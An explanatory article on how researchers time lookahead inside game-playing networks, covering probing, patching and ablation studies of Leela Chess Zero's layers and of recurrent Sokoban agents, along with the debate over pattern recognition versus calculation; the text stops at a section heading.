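# When future moves appear inside game-playing networks: timing lookahead by layer and by internal tick

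## What it means to time a future move inside a network

Some game-playing neural networks hold information about moves they have not yet made. While a chess network is choosing its next move, its intermediate activations may already encode the square where it will give mate two turns later. An agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, may encode the route of a box it has not yet touched. Researchers call it *lookahead* when a network uses information about future moves, or their consequences, to choose its current move.

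Several studies since 2024 have tried to find when information about future moves appears during a network's computation. A neural network computes in a fixed order of stages, and a researcher can stop it after any stage and inspect the numbers it has produced, called its *activations*. Timing a future move means finding the stage at which the move first appears in the activations or first affects the output.

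Nearly all the evidence comes from a chess network whose fifteen stages run once each and from a family of Sokoban agents whose three layers run repeatedly.

### A chess move in one pass

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the two work together. The network has a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of possible future positions. It spends most of its visits on moves that the policy head rates highly or that lead to positions with a good predicted result, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. A programmer can inspect this lookahead directly, because the tree stores each future position as a separate entry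 that can be printed.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without tree search. They gave it one position, ran it once from input to output, and took the policy head's probabilities as its answer. A network can still play well this way. A Lichess bot that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network and no search reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. The network is strong partly because Leela's developers trained it on the results of searches run with an earlier model, so it learned to predict in a single pass where a search would put its visits. It could do that with a very large stock of rules of thumb or with some lookahead of its own, and we can't tell which from a rating.

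Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of words or pieces of words. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, its *residual stream*, which each of the fifteen layers updates in two stages. First, each of the layer's 24 attention heads computes a weight for every pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 in all), which determines how much information one square receives from another. A small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same network.

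At the top, the policy head turns each square's final vector into two new vectors, one for the square as a starting point and one for the square as a destination. The raw score, or *logit*, of a move from square *s* to square *t* is the product of the two:

logit(*s* → *t*) = source(*s*) · target(*t*)

The head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. At the end of the network, the score of a knight move to g6 depends only on the vectors of the knight's present square and of g6, the move's *target square*. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle of the network might similarly store a future move on the squares that move involves. Researchers can use this guess to choose which squares to examine. Without knowing where to look, timing a future move in a network of this size would be nearly hopeless.

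Comparing the chess studies requires knowing how each one numbers layers and which positions its network receives. Sandmann and colleagues count layers from zero, so L0 is the first and L14 the last. Jenner and colleagues very probably do the same. They describe the attention head L12H12 as "the 12th head in the 12th layer", which taken literally would count from one, but Sandmann and colleagues built on their code and use the same label for the same head. The original Leela receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues finetuned a version that needs only the current position, because it is hard to make small edits to a whole game history. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also used that version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly kept the original.

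### Sokoban, and an agent that computes in ticks

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and must push every box onto a target, one square at a time. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and if that corner is not a target, the level is lost. An early push can therefore make a level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes apparent. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The levels in these studies have four boxes.

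Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used the game to find out whether an agent could learn to plan when nobody had built planning into it. Their agent is *model-free*: it learns from reward alone, with no explicit model of the game's rules in which to try out moves. They named the design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a memory module laid out like the board, with a stack of numbers for each square, and it updates each square with small filters that cover the square and its neighbours. A DRC(*D*,*N*) agent piles *D* such modules on top of one another and runs the whole pile *N* times before every action. Each run is a *tick*. With *s* for the agent's memory and *i* for the encoded picture of the board, the three ticks of a DRC(3,3) agent at game step *t* are

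*s*ₜ = *f*( *f*( *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ)

Every tick applies the same function *f* with the same weights, though the three layers inside *f* each have their own. The top layer's output also feeds the bottom layer at the next tick. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives the depth as *D* · *N* layers of sequential computation per action, or nine for DRC(3,3). Each step starts from *s*ₜ₋₁, where the previous step ended, so an unfinished plan can carry over.

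DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels after a billion steps of training, against 96% for a large conventional network. Guez and colleagues also arranged the same nine modules in other ways. Nine different layers run once learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good, while one layer run nine times did worse. A network therefore doesn't need repetition to play Sokoban well, which is a reason to be cautious when interpreting the ticks.

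Two groups have since examined the internals of DRC(3,3) agents. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own agent on an 8 × 8 board with a symbolic input. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed the open-source network from the 2024 Sokoban paper, which takes a colour image as input.

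### Moves, layers, ticks and steps

Four different things can count as "later" in this literature, and they are easy to mix up.

How far ahead a move lies is counted in game moves. In the chess studies, a *move* is one turn by one side, which chess players call a ply. The 1st move is the one the player must choose now, the 2nd is the opponent's reply, and the 3rd is the player's next move. Researchers know which 3rd move to look for because the puzzle data include the best line of play for both sides, called the *principal variation*. Sokoban has a single player, so a plan consists of the agent's own steps and the resulting pushes.

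Layers are the only internal measure of time in Leela. The network makes one pass through its fifteen layers and then outputs a move. The finetuned version carries no information from one chess move to the next.

A *tick* is one pass through a DRC agent's three layers. An *environment step* is one action in the game, which takes three ticks in DRC(3,3). Researchers can also give the agent *thinking steps* at the start of a level, during which it computes without acting. Guez and colleagues found that their agent solved considerably more levels with these extra steps.

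The studies compare the first of these scales with the other three to test whether moves further ahead in the game appear at later layers or ticks, at earlier ones, or at no particular time. In Leela, an attention head can carry information between any two squares of the chessboard within one layer, so distance on the board adds no delay, and fifteen layers leave room for a seven-move line even at two layers per move. A DRC filter is three squares wide and shifts information by about one square per layer, so a long box path should take longer to lay out than a short one. Each DRC module also broadcasts averages and maxima over the whole board, which is a faster route, but a board-wide average is poorly suited to laying out a path.

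### What each method dates

Researchers have four main tools for this work, and each of them puts a date on a different event.

Researchers use probes to find the point at which information becomes readable in a network. A probe is a small classifier that they train on a finished network's activations to recover a chosen fact. They train a separate probe for each layer and compare the accuracies. For Leela, the fact is a future move, and Jenner and colleagues' probe scores pairs of squares. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. This label doesn't include when the push happens, so researchers have to determine how far ahead it is from the game the agent actually played.

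A probe always needs a control. The position on the board already determines the best line, so a powerful enough classifier could solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would not be evidence about the network. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Bush and colleagues also trained their probes on the raw board, and kept them small, with 160 parameters in the single-square version. Even with good controls, a probe shows only a correlation. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcaster Filan that he would be "pretty worried" about any claim of mechanism based on the probing result alone.

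**Activation patching** shows when the output depends on what is stored in a given place. Researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change. They then rerun it on the original puzzle, but replace the vector at one square and layer with the corresponding vector from the corrupted run. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, the output still depended on information stored at that square at that layer.

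The results depend heavily on the choice of corruption. Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept changes that pushed Leela's probability for the formerly best move below 10% but lowered that move's log-odds in a much weaker network by no more than 0.2. From these, they chose the change that affected the weak network least. A change that strongly affects Leela but barely affects the weak network probably bears on whatever Leela computes beyond rules of thumb.

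The resulting curve rises and then falls. Patching a square does nothing until the effect of the change reaches it, because both runs hold the same values there until then. Patching does little once other squares have picked up the information they need. The architecture determines in advance which squares matter in the early and late layers, so only the results in between are discoveries. The altered square has to matter most in early layers because it is the only place where the input boards differ, and the 1st move's target square has to matter in late layers because the policy head computes the move's score from it.

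Researchers state the size of an effect as a *log-odds reduction*. For a probability *p*,

log-odds(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

The largest average reduction in the correct move's log-odds that Jenner and colleagues stress is 1.88, from patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10. Suppose the network gave the correct move a probability of 50% before the intervention, so the odds were 1 to 1 and the log-odds were 0. Afterwards the log-odds are −1.88, the odds are e^−1.88 ≈ 0.153, and the probability is 0.153 / 1.153, or about 13%. A reduction of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.5, wherever they started. A move at 90% would fall to 58% and still be the network's choice, and a move at 99% would fall only to 94%. Log-odds make effects comparable across positions, but they don't show whether the network would have changed its move. The effect also varies around the average. Jenner told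 Filan that some puzzles show basically no effect, while in others the probability drops from 50% or 60% to 10% or less.

**Ablation**, which means setting a component to zero and measuring how much worse the output gets, can show when information moves from one place to another. The component can be as small as a single attention weight, such as the one through which g6 takes information from h4. A head in layer 12 reads the output of layer 11, so if zeroing this weight in that head makes the network's output worse, at least some of the transfer happens in layer 12. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the method to a network with memory. They zeroed the value that a memory channel had kept from earlier and let the network recompute it from the observation and the other channels. Any resulting loss suggests that the channel had been storing information over several steps.

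Ablations need a control as much as probes do, since almost any damage may make a network play badly. Jenner and his co-authors tried subtracting a probe's direction from Leela's activations. Jenner told Filan that this often spoiled the network's play, but that random changes did too. Zeroing one attention weight is informative when it has a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 in the same head.

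**The logit lens** dates the point at which the output head would act on the information. The method comes from work on language models: take the activations after some intermediate layer, skip the remaining layers, and let the output head make its choice then and there. In Leela this takes some extra care. Many transformers leave the running vector alone and let each layer add to it. Leela rescales the vector itself after every addition:

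**h**′ = LayerNorm(α**h** + attention(**h**)), followed by **h** = LayerNorm(α**h**′ + feedforward(**h**′)), with α ≈ 2.34

A vector taken out after layer 7 has missed all the later rescalings, so it is not in the form that the policy head normally receives. Sandmann and colleagues solved this by setting the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero while keeping those layers' normalisation steps, minus the constant offsets. They then passed all 64 vectors through the unchanged policy head to get a complete set of move probabilities for every layer. They decided against a trained decoder because it learns to reproduce the final output, and so would tend to erase the cases where a middle layer's output differs from the final one.

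The policy head scores only moves for the current position, so the 3rd move never appears in the lens's output. The lens can show only when the 1st move rises to the top of the ranking, which may or may not be due to the 3rd.

### Why the dates disagree

For one and the same future move these methods can give four different layers without anyone having made a mistake.

A probe may recover information that the network doesn't use. Cruz's probes recovered something about the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, but patching gave no conclusive sign that Leela's choice of move depended on this information. A network may also use a fact that it stores in a form too complicated for a simple probe, which will then detect the fact late or not at all. Cruz points out that patching can miss information spread over several squares, because the other squares can compensate when one is swapped.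 Similarly, ablating one attention weight will miss a transfer that several heads share.

The lens can detect a move too late or too early. A middle layer may have already determined the correct move in a form that the policy head cannot yet use, in which case the lens detects it late. The correct move may also rank first early without any lookahead, because many winning moves in puzzles are checks or captures, and a simple bias toward those would find some of them.

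Information about a future move can also disappear in later layers. Cruz found that the accuracy of his probes for future moves mostly climbs through the network and then drops sharply at the last layer, and he suspects that information about later moves is of little use to the output heads by then. The question "When does the 3rd move appear?" therefore has a sensible answer only if we specify the detection method and whether we want the first layer where it detects the move, the layer where the signal is strongest, or the last layer where it detects the move.

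### A forced mate and four hypotheses

Jenner and colleagues work through a chess position in which White has only one winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. The target squares of the three moves are g6, g6 and h4. The 1st and 2nd moves share a target square in 83% of the puzzles used in the study, so the square alone often cannot distinguish them. The network has a single pass in which to choose the knight move, and the question is how the three moves might be laid out over its layers.

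A network might *unroll the line forward*, as a beginner does, considering the knight move, then the pawn capture, then the rook mate. It might *chain backward*, starting from a rook on h4 and arriving at the knight sacrifice that makes it work. It might compute the moves *in parallel*, perhaps because it has learned the whole combination as one pattern. Or it might represent all three moves weakly from early on and strengthen them together, which is *gradual refinement*. This last idea is quite natural given earlier work, which found that networks with residual streams tend to improve their predictions by small additions from layer to layer. Bush and colleagues suspect something similar in their Sokoban agent.

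| Hypothesis | Order of appearance | Transfer between g6 and h4 | Shape over the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward unrolling | 1st move, then 3rd | g6 to h4, then the result back to g6 | separate onsets, later for more distant moves |
| Backward chaining | 3rd move, then 1st | h4 to g6 | separate onsets, earlier for more distant moves |
| Parallel computation | all in the same layer or nearly so | none needed | one shared jump |
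| Gradual refinement | all present early, faintly | none needed | one shared slope |

The strictest form of the first two hypotheses is a *step-to-depth match*, in which each step of a search has its own layer or tick, in the same order.

The predictions are harder to tell apart than they look. Suppose patching shows that h4 matters in the middle layers and g6 towards the end. Backward chaining predicts that order, but g6 will matter at the end under any hypothesis, because the policy head needs the result there. A network that unrolled the line forward would also have to move its evaluation of the rook move from h4 back to g6, and from that stage on the two procedures look alike. To separate them, a researcher would have to find some early dependence of h4 on the knight move as a candidate. Jenner conceded in his conversation with Filan that the paper's experiments do not show whether the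 network starts from a desirable mate and prepares for it, or goes through its present moves and looks for a good follow-up to each.

Jenner and colleagues' probe is given the 1st move's target square and uses it to predict the 3rd move, so its accuracy cannot show which of the two moves the network found first.

Parallel computation and gradual refinement differ only in the shape of a curve, and averaging over puzzles distorts that shape. If the 3rd move appeared abruptly in every puzzle, at layer 5 in some and at layer 10 in others, the average over thousands of puzzles would still be a gentle slope. A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence that the move appears gradually in any single position, and stronger evidence requires looking at individual positions.

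A network can also use more than one procedure. Bush and colleagues show a single Sokoban agent extending a plan forward from a box towards a target on one board, extending a plan backward from a target towards a box on another, and extending many parts of a plan at once on a third.

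## The third move in Leela, layer by layer

Leela's output depends on a future move most heavily about two thirds of the way through the network. Jenner and colleagues found that in layer 10 the target square of the 3rd move mattered far more than the comparison squares. After layer 12, the target square of the 1st move dominated. Both findings are averages over one unusual kind of position, so they depend on how the researchers chose those positions.

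### Puzzles that a small network fails

Lichess, an online chess site, offers puzzles generated automatically from human games. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 of these puzzles and kept 22,500, or 2.5%.

They used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, to select the puzzles. It is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, less than half a percent of Leela's size. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at least 50% and Little Demon 2 gave each of them at most 10%. Little Demon 2 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%.

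The 10% limit applies to the follow-up as well as the opening move. In the forced mate that begins with knight to g6, Little Demon 2 must have given the mating rook move no more than 10%, even with the position after the capture as its input. Leela's 50% threshold also applies to each position separately, so Leela would play the annotated 3rd move if it reached that position. Otherwise the researchers wouldn't know which future move to look for. They needed a predictable reply for the same reason. If Black had two good answers, the 3rd move would depend on which one Black chose.

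Jenner and colleagues set these thresholds by looking through a few puzzles and report that they did not tune them on the results. In his LessWrong post about the paper, Jenner recalls that early results were noisy and the effects often small, and that the results became cleaner at once when the team discarded everything a weaker network could solve. This filtering is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but the resulting layer numbers describe hard tactical positions. Jenner adds, from anecdotal evidence only, that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. He told Filan his best guess is that some lookahead always takes place, but that the output depends on it less in easier positions because rules of thumb already give the answer.

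The team also used Little Demon 2 to choose the altered boards for patching. A typical position had a few hundred candidates. Besides applying the thresholds on each network's response, they rejected any change that raised Leela's estimate of the player's chances (win probability minus loss probability) by more than 0.1. Such a change might put Black's queen where White can take it, and knight to g6 would then lose probability only because taking the queen was better. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least according to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

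The altered square in the forced mate is h6. The black king stands on h8 and the rook mates from h4, so a piece on h6 would block the check. A network that responded only to the familiar pattern of the sacrifice would still play the knight move in the altered position, where it no longer works.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

Patching one square at a time in this position shows that the most important square changes with depth. In an early layer, replacing the vector on h6 does the most damage. In the middle layers the most important square is h4, and in the late layers it is g6. The average over all the puzzles shows the same progression, from the altered square to the 3rd move's target square and then to the 1st move's target square.

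Patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 reduces the log odds by an average of 1.88, with an error of 0.04 (two standard errors). For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle and averaged those maxima, which gave 0.55. This is a strict comparison because it picks the strongest square in each puzzle, while the 3rd move's square was fixed in advance. The 3rd move's square still had more than three times the effect. If it mattered only because it tends to lie in a busy part of the board, some neighbouring square should often have mattered as much.

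The two boards differ at h6, so by the middle layers the vector on h4 must contain information that depends on h6. In this position, that information is plausibly whether a rook on h4 would give mate, but patching doesn't show what the information is.

The peak at layer 10 is probably closer to when information about the 3rd move leaves h4 than to when it arrives, so it should not be read as the moment when the network works out that move. The information could have been building up on h4 for several layers before then, and patching h4 stops mattering only once the information has reached the other squares that use it.

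For the NeurIPS version, the team repeated the experiments using Leela's value head, measuring the log-odds of winning instead of the log-odds of the correct move. The results were broadly the same, as one would expect because both heads sit on top of the same fifteen layers. On these puzzles, the 3rd move's square therefore affects Leela's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

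### One attention weight in layer 12

If h4 matters at layer 10 and g6 matters at the end, something should carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues looked for it by patching the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. One head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

In an attention weight, the *query* is the square that receives information and the *key* is the square that supplies it. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights had the 1st move's target square as query and the 3rd move's target square as key. In the forced mate, the weight with that query and key carries information from h4 to g6. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one, though the information still moves forward through the network's layers.

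They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, yet removing one of them can make it miss the correct move.

The transfer takes place in layer 12 and is the most precisely dated event in the study. This timing matches the patching curves, in which the 3rd move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's square dominates after layer 12.

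L12H12 accounts for only part of the changeover. Knocking it out caused a reduction of 1.5 or more in over 10% of puzzles, but the effect was smaller in the large majority. The average reduction, measured on the value head's output, was 0.49, and the researchers judge L12H12 to be about as important for the choice of move. Patching the whole 3rd-move square caused a reduction of 1.88. The two interventions are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that information also leaves the square by other routes. Jenner and colleagues call L12H12 "one mechanism" behind the shift and allow that other heads may play a similar role.

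### Heads that follow the pieces

L12H12 brings the result of the 3rd move back to the 1st. The network would also need to work out what the 3rd move achieves, and the researchers looked for this in heads whose attention patterns resemble the moves of a chess piece. In a "knight head", for instance, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They also saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces, and suspect that Leela handles queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

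Their test blocks the information that flows out of the 3rd move's target square through the heads for the piece that will move there. For a rook move to h4, they would zero every weight in the rook heads that has h4 as its key, except the link to d4, where the rook currently stands. Keeping that link lets the network still represent the rook move itself, but it should lose the effect of a rook on h4 on the squares around it.

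They ran this test only on puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, because a line that has already ended leaves few consequences to work out. The forced mate is therefore too short for the test and only illustrates the method. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's links in the heads for other pieces, or cutting the links of a random square, had little effect.

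This effect is larger and more consistent than that of the single weight in L12H12, but the intervention is also far broader, disabling more than twenty heads at once. It gives no information about timing, because the 78 piece-movement heads are spread fairly evenly through all fifteen layers and all the heads for the relevant piece were disabled together. Disabling them one layer at a time would be more informative, since it could show the layer at which the damage stops. If the consequences of the 3rd move had to be computed before L12H12 could pass them on, disabling the heads in layers 13 and 14 should do little harm.

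Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the heads must also serve simpler purposes, such as registering which pieces attack which squares on the current board. The random-square control makes a purely generic explanation unlikely, since a random square also has rook lines running out of it. But the third move's target square is often close to the enemy king, unlike most random squares.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

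The patching and ablation results show that the network needs whatever information is on the 3rd move's square, but not that the 3rd move can be identified from the activations. To test whether it can, the researchers trained a probe modelled on L12H12.

An attention head scores a pair of squares by multiplying the vector of each by a learned matrix and taking the product of the results. If L12H12 gives a high score to the pair made up of the 1st and 3rd moves' target squares, a similar calculation might pick out the 3rd move's square from the 64 candidates. With **h**(*y*) for the vector on square *y* after a given layer, and *t*₁ for the 1st move's target square, the probe computes a score for every square and converts the scores into probabilities:

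*z*(*y*) = (*U* **h**(*y*)) · (*V* **h**(*t*₁)) + *c*

P(the 3rd move lands on *y*) = exp *z*(*y*) / Σ exp *z*(*y*′), summed over all 64 squares *y*′

Training sets the matrices *U* and *V*, which each turn a vector of 768 numbers into a vector of 32. The constant *c*, as written, is the same for every square, so it cancels out. The probe is called *bilinear* because its score is linear in each of the two vectors separately. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, takes the 3rd move's target square and predicts the square the piece will come from.

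This might not have worked, because Leela does not compute its attention weights from such products alone. A component specific to Leela, called smolgen, uses the whole board's activations to add its own contribution to every score. L12H12 might therefore have depended on smolgen to find the right square. The probe finds that square without smolgen, so the bilinear part is enough.

The team trained one probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises through the network and peaks after layer 12 at 92%, give or take one percentage point. The same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same selection criteria, obtained 23,601 solved puzzles, and reached 90%.

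The random-weights control matters here because the probe has 49,152 parameters in *U* and *V* but fewer than 16,000 training puzzles. A random network still carries the position through its layers in scrambled form, so 15% is roughly what the probe can achieve from the position and the given 1st move, without any learned chess computation. The remaining 77 points come from something Leela learned. The 15% is well above the 1.6% of a blind guess among 64 squares, presumably because follow-up moves tend to land in certain places.

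The probe's accuracy peaks two layers later than the patching effect. This may be because, after layer 12, L12H12 has copied information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square. The probe compares these two squares, and matching them should be easier once one holds information from the other. The accuracy also rises over many layers, and Jenner and colleagues don't mention a sudden jump. That would fit gradual refinement, although an average curve is weak evidence for it.

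### A later move at an earlier layer

The knight moves to g6 before the rook moves to h4 in the game, but h4 matters in earlier layers of the network than g6 does. Under the simplest form of forward unrolling, we would expect g6 to matter first, at least if patching detected each move as the network processed it.

Parallel computation and gradual refinement do not need the transfer in layer 12, so neither can fully explain the puzzles where cutting it does serious damage. Backward chaining and forward unrolling both need it, and these experiments do not distinguish between them. The piece-movement experiment cut the flow of information out of the 3rd move's square, but no experiment in this study cut the flow into it from the 1st move's square.

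Patching finds no separate range of layers where the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, is important. There should be one between those for the 3rd and 1st moves if Leela worked backward through the line one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why it is missing and suggest two reasons. The first is that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, which is nearly certain because they required even Little Demon 2 to find it. The second is that the measurement may be one-sided. If patching destroys the information that Black can take the knight, the knight move looks no worse than before, so its log-odds don't fall.

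A harder problem is that the 1st and 2nd moves share a target square in 83% of the puzzles. When patching g6 does damage, the lost information could therefore concern either move. L12H12 is ambiguous in the same way, because a link from h4 to the 1st move's target square is also a link to the 2nd's. The overlap comes partly from how the puzzles were selected. It is 47% among the original Lichess puzzles, and the filter probably raises it because Little Demon 2 is bad at finding sacrifices.

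The researchers therefore looked separately at the 17% of puzzles, nearly 4,000, where the two squares differ. The patching curves, the piece-movement result and the probe result keep their general form in these puzzles but are weaker. Here the 2nd move's square counts as one of the "other squares", and the 1st move's square has a far larger effect than any of those, as it must in late layers. There is still no sign of a separate stage for the reply.

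In puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves' squares differ, zeroing L12H12's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's does less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights, the opposite of the main result. Zeroing the link from the 3rd move's square to the 2nd's has an even smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues conclude that the 1st move's square is probably the one that matters, even in puzzles where the two squares coincide. That may be right, but it relies on comparing two weak effects in puzzles where they suspect the head is doing something different.

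Cruz later sorted the puzzles more finely and found the same limit. He labels each puzzle by its sequence of target squares, so 112 means the first two moves share a square and the third goes elsewhere, while 123 means three different squares. Patching L12H12 causes a drop of 0.73 in set 112, larger than for any other head in any of the three-move sets. In sets 122 and 123, no head has a strong effect. In set 111, where all three moves land on one square, the layer 11 heads L11H10 and L11H13 matter more than L12H12. L12H12 has no information to move between squares there, because the first and third moves share a square.

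The layer 12 timing for the transfer therefore applies only to tactics in which the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved. When the reply lands elsewhere, the 3rd move's square still matters in the middle layers, but researchers haven't found one head that brings the information back on its own. Several heads may do it together. Cruz also extended the patching to the 5th and 7th moves, and Sandmann and colleagues found a similar sequence of layers in puzzles that the full network gets wrong.

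### The objection from pattern recognition

Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead" in their June 2024 preprint and "clear evidence" in the NeurIPS version. Readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Jenner had presented the work, were already arguing about whether it was evidence of lookahead at all.

In the comments on Jenner's post, the user p.b. proposed that Leela has learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. On this account, the network learns that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It then learns the exceptions one by one, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would need information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so damaging h4 would make it miss the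 knight move. Its activations would also indicate where the rook is going. In p.b.'s view, the paper's methods can't distinguish this network from one that looks ahead, even in principle.

The difference would show in positions unlike those in training. If no training game had included a piece that blocks the rook's mate, a pattern recogniser would have no basis for rejecting knight to g6 when a bishop could block. A network that played through the line would find the block after the rook move and reject the knight sacrifice.

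Jenner answered that he saw no sharp boundary between a lookup table and a general search procedure. A network could memorise the pattern for these exact squares, apply it equally to the mirror image with the king on a8, or learn the more general fact that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6 because capturing opens the file. Further steps like these could lead to general search, and he would place Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks the attention heads are the best evidence for some generality, because the same heads do the same job over a wide range of positions. He considers the probe more debatable.

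The two also discussed a thought experiment, which neither of them ran. A network would be trained both to choose moves and to announce forced mates, but one tactical motif would be left out of the mate training only. p.b. expected the network's success rate at announcing mates that use that motif to be at or near zero. Jenner expected success for a narrow motif but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank, where he thought the answer would depend on how much computation the two tasks share.

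In September 2024, p.b. published a different kind of test, based on Leela's value head, in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating combination because its computation includes the mate, its predicted chance of winning should be high, whereas the prediction might well stay moderate if Leela chooses the move by pattern. To get positions unlike those in Leela's training, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of the German chess composition society Schwalbe. Removing invalid problems and those with more than one winning move left 1,895, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

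Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Its predicted chance of winning averaged around 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% on those it failed. Leela solved longer mates more often than short ones. When White was far enough behind in material, the predicted chance dropped to about zero even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move, though material would not matter to a player who had seen the mate.

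These results are hard to reconcile with the view that Leela generally calculates. p.b. concedes that Leela could still rely mostly on pattern recognition and occasionally on lookahead, but thinks the results rule out deliberate calculation as the source of a substantial part of its strength.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. If Leela can't work out most of them, it will still get many first moves right because they are natural moves, and there is then no reason to expect a confident evaluation from the value head. His team had tried to exclude such lucky hits by discarding puzzles in which Little Demon 2 also found the move. p.b. had considered a similar filter but decided against it, because critics could then say that the problems had been picked to make networks fail. Jenner agreed that lookahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, but he did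 not think anything had been ruled out.

Jenner has the stronger argument on the narrower question. Every puzzle in his set has a nearly forced reply, which composed problems need not have, and a network could look three moves ahead in forced lines without being able to solve a mate in eight. The value-head results in the NeurIPS version also give his side some support, because they show that the evaluation depends on the 3rd move's square in the puzzles where the paper claims lookahead. But p.b.'s original point still holds. A recogniser of long patterns could collect the relevant information on h4 in the middle layers and pass it to g6 in layer 12, and every curve in the paper would look the same.

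How much this matters depends on the definition of lookahead. A pattern that includes the rook's arrival on h4 qualifies if lookahead means any use of information about future moves. The layers in this study don't establish lookahead in the narrower sense of going through the moves in some order, since a network can recognise a whole combination without taking its moves one at a time. Jenner and colleagues looked at one line per puzzle and never claimed that Leela *searches*, in the sense of comparing several lines. Jenner told Filan about positions with two winning first moves, where interfering with either one left Leela's evaluation high and interfering with both lowered it, as if one working move were enough. The team tried this on only a handful of positions and never turned it into an experiment.

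## Fifth and seventh moves in Leela

In a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Cruz extended Jenner and colleagues' experiments on Leela to the 5th and 7th moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The clearest transfers between squares occurred in layers 12 and 13, whether the information came from the 3rd, 5th or 7th move. If Leela used one layer for each move, a longer line would take more layers, and Leela would transfer information about the 7th move in different layers than information about the 3rd.

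### A label for each kind of line

Moves in a longer line can share target squares in many more ways than three moves can, and Cruz extends labels such as 112 and 123 to cover them. Each digit stands for one move's target square. The first target square is 1, each new square gets the next number, and a move to a square already used repeats that square's number.

Suppose White moves a knight to g6 and a black pawn takes it. White then moves a rook to h4, a black bishop takes it, and White's queen mates on h7. The target squares are g6, g6, h4, h4 and h7, so the label is 11223. If Black had answered the rook move with king to g8, the fourth square would have been new and the label would have been 11234.

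The label ignores the squares that pieces start from. When Cruz also split the 112 puzzles by starting square, the patching results hardly changed. He also sorts puzzles by length, so 112 contains only lines that end with the 3rd move, whereas Jenner and his co-authors had counted a puzzle like 11234 in the same group.

For lines of three and five moves, Cruz reused the earlier set of about 22,000 puzzles. For seven moves, he had to relax the filter to collect about 2,200 new ones. The weak comparison network could now give the 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to find the opponent's reply. Leela still had to give the 1st, 2nd and 3rd moves at least 50% each, but there was no minimum for the 5th and 7th. In some of these puzzles, Leela might therefore give a different 7th move a higher probability than the annotated one, which would weaken any trace of the annotated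 move in its activations.

### What the probes recover

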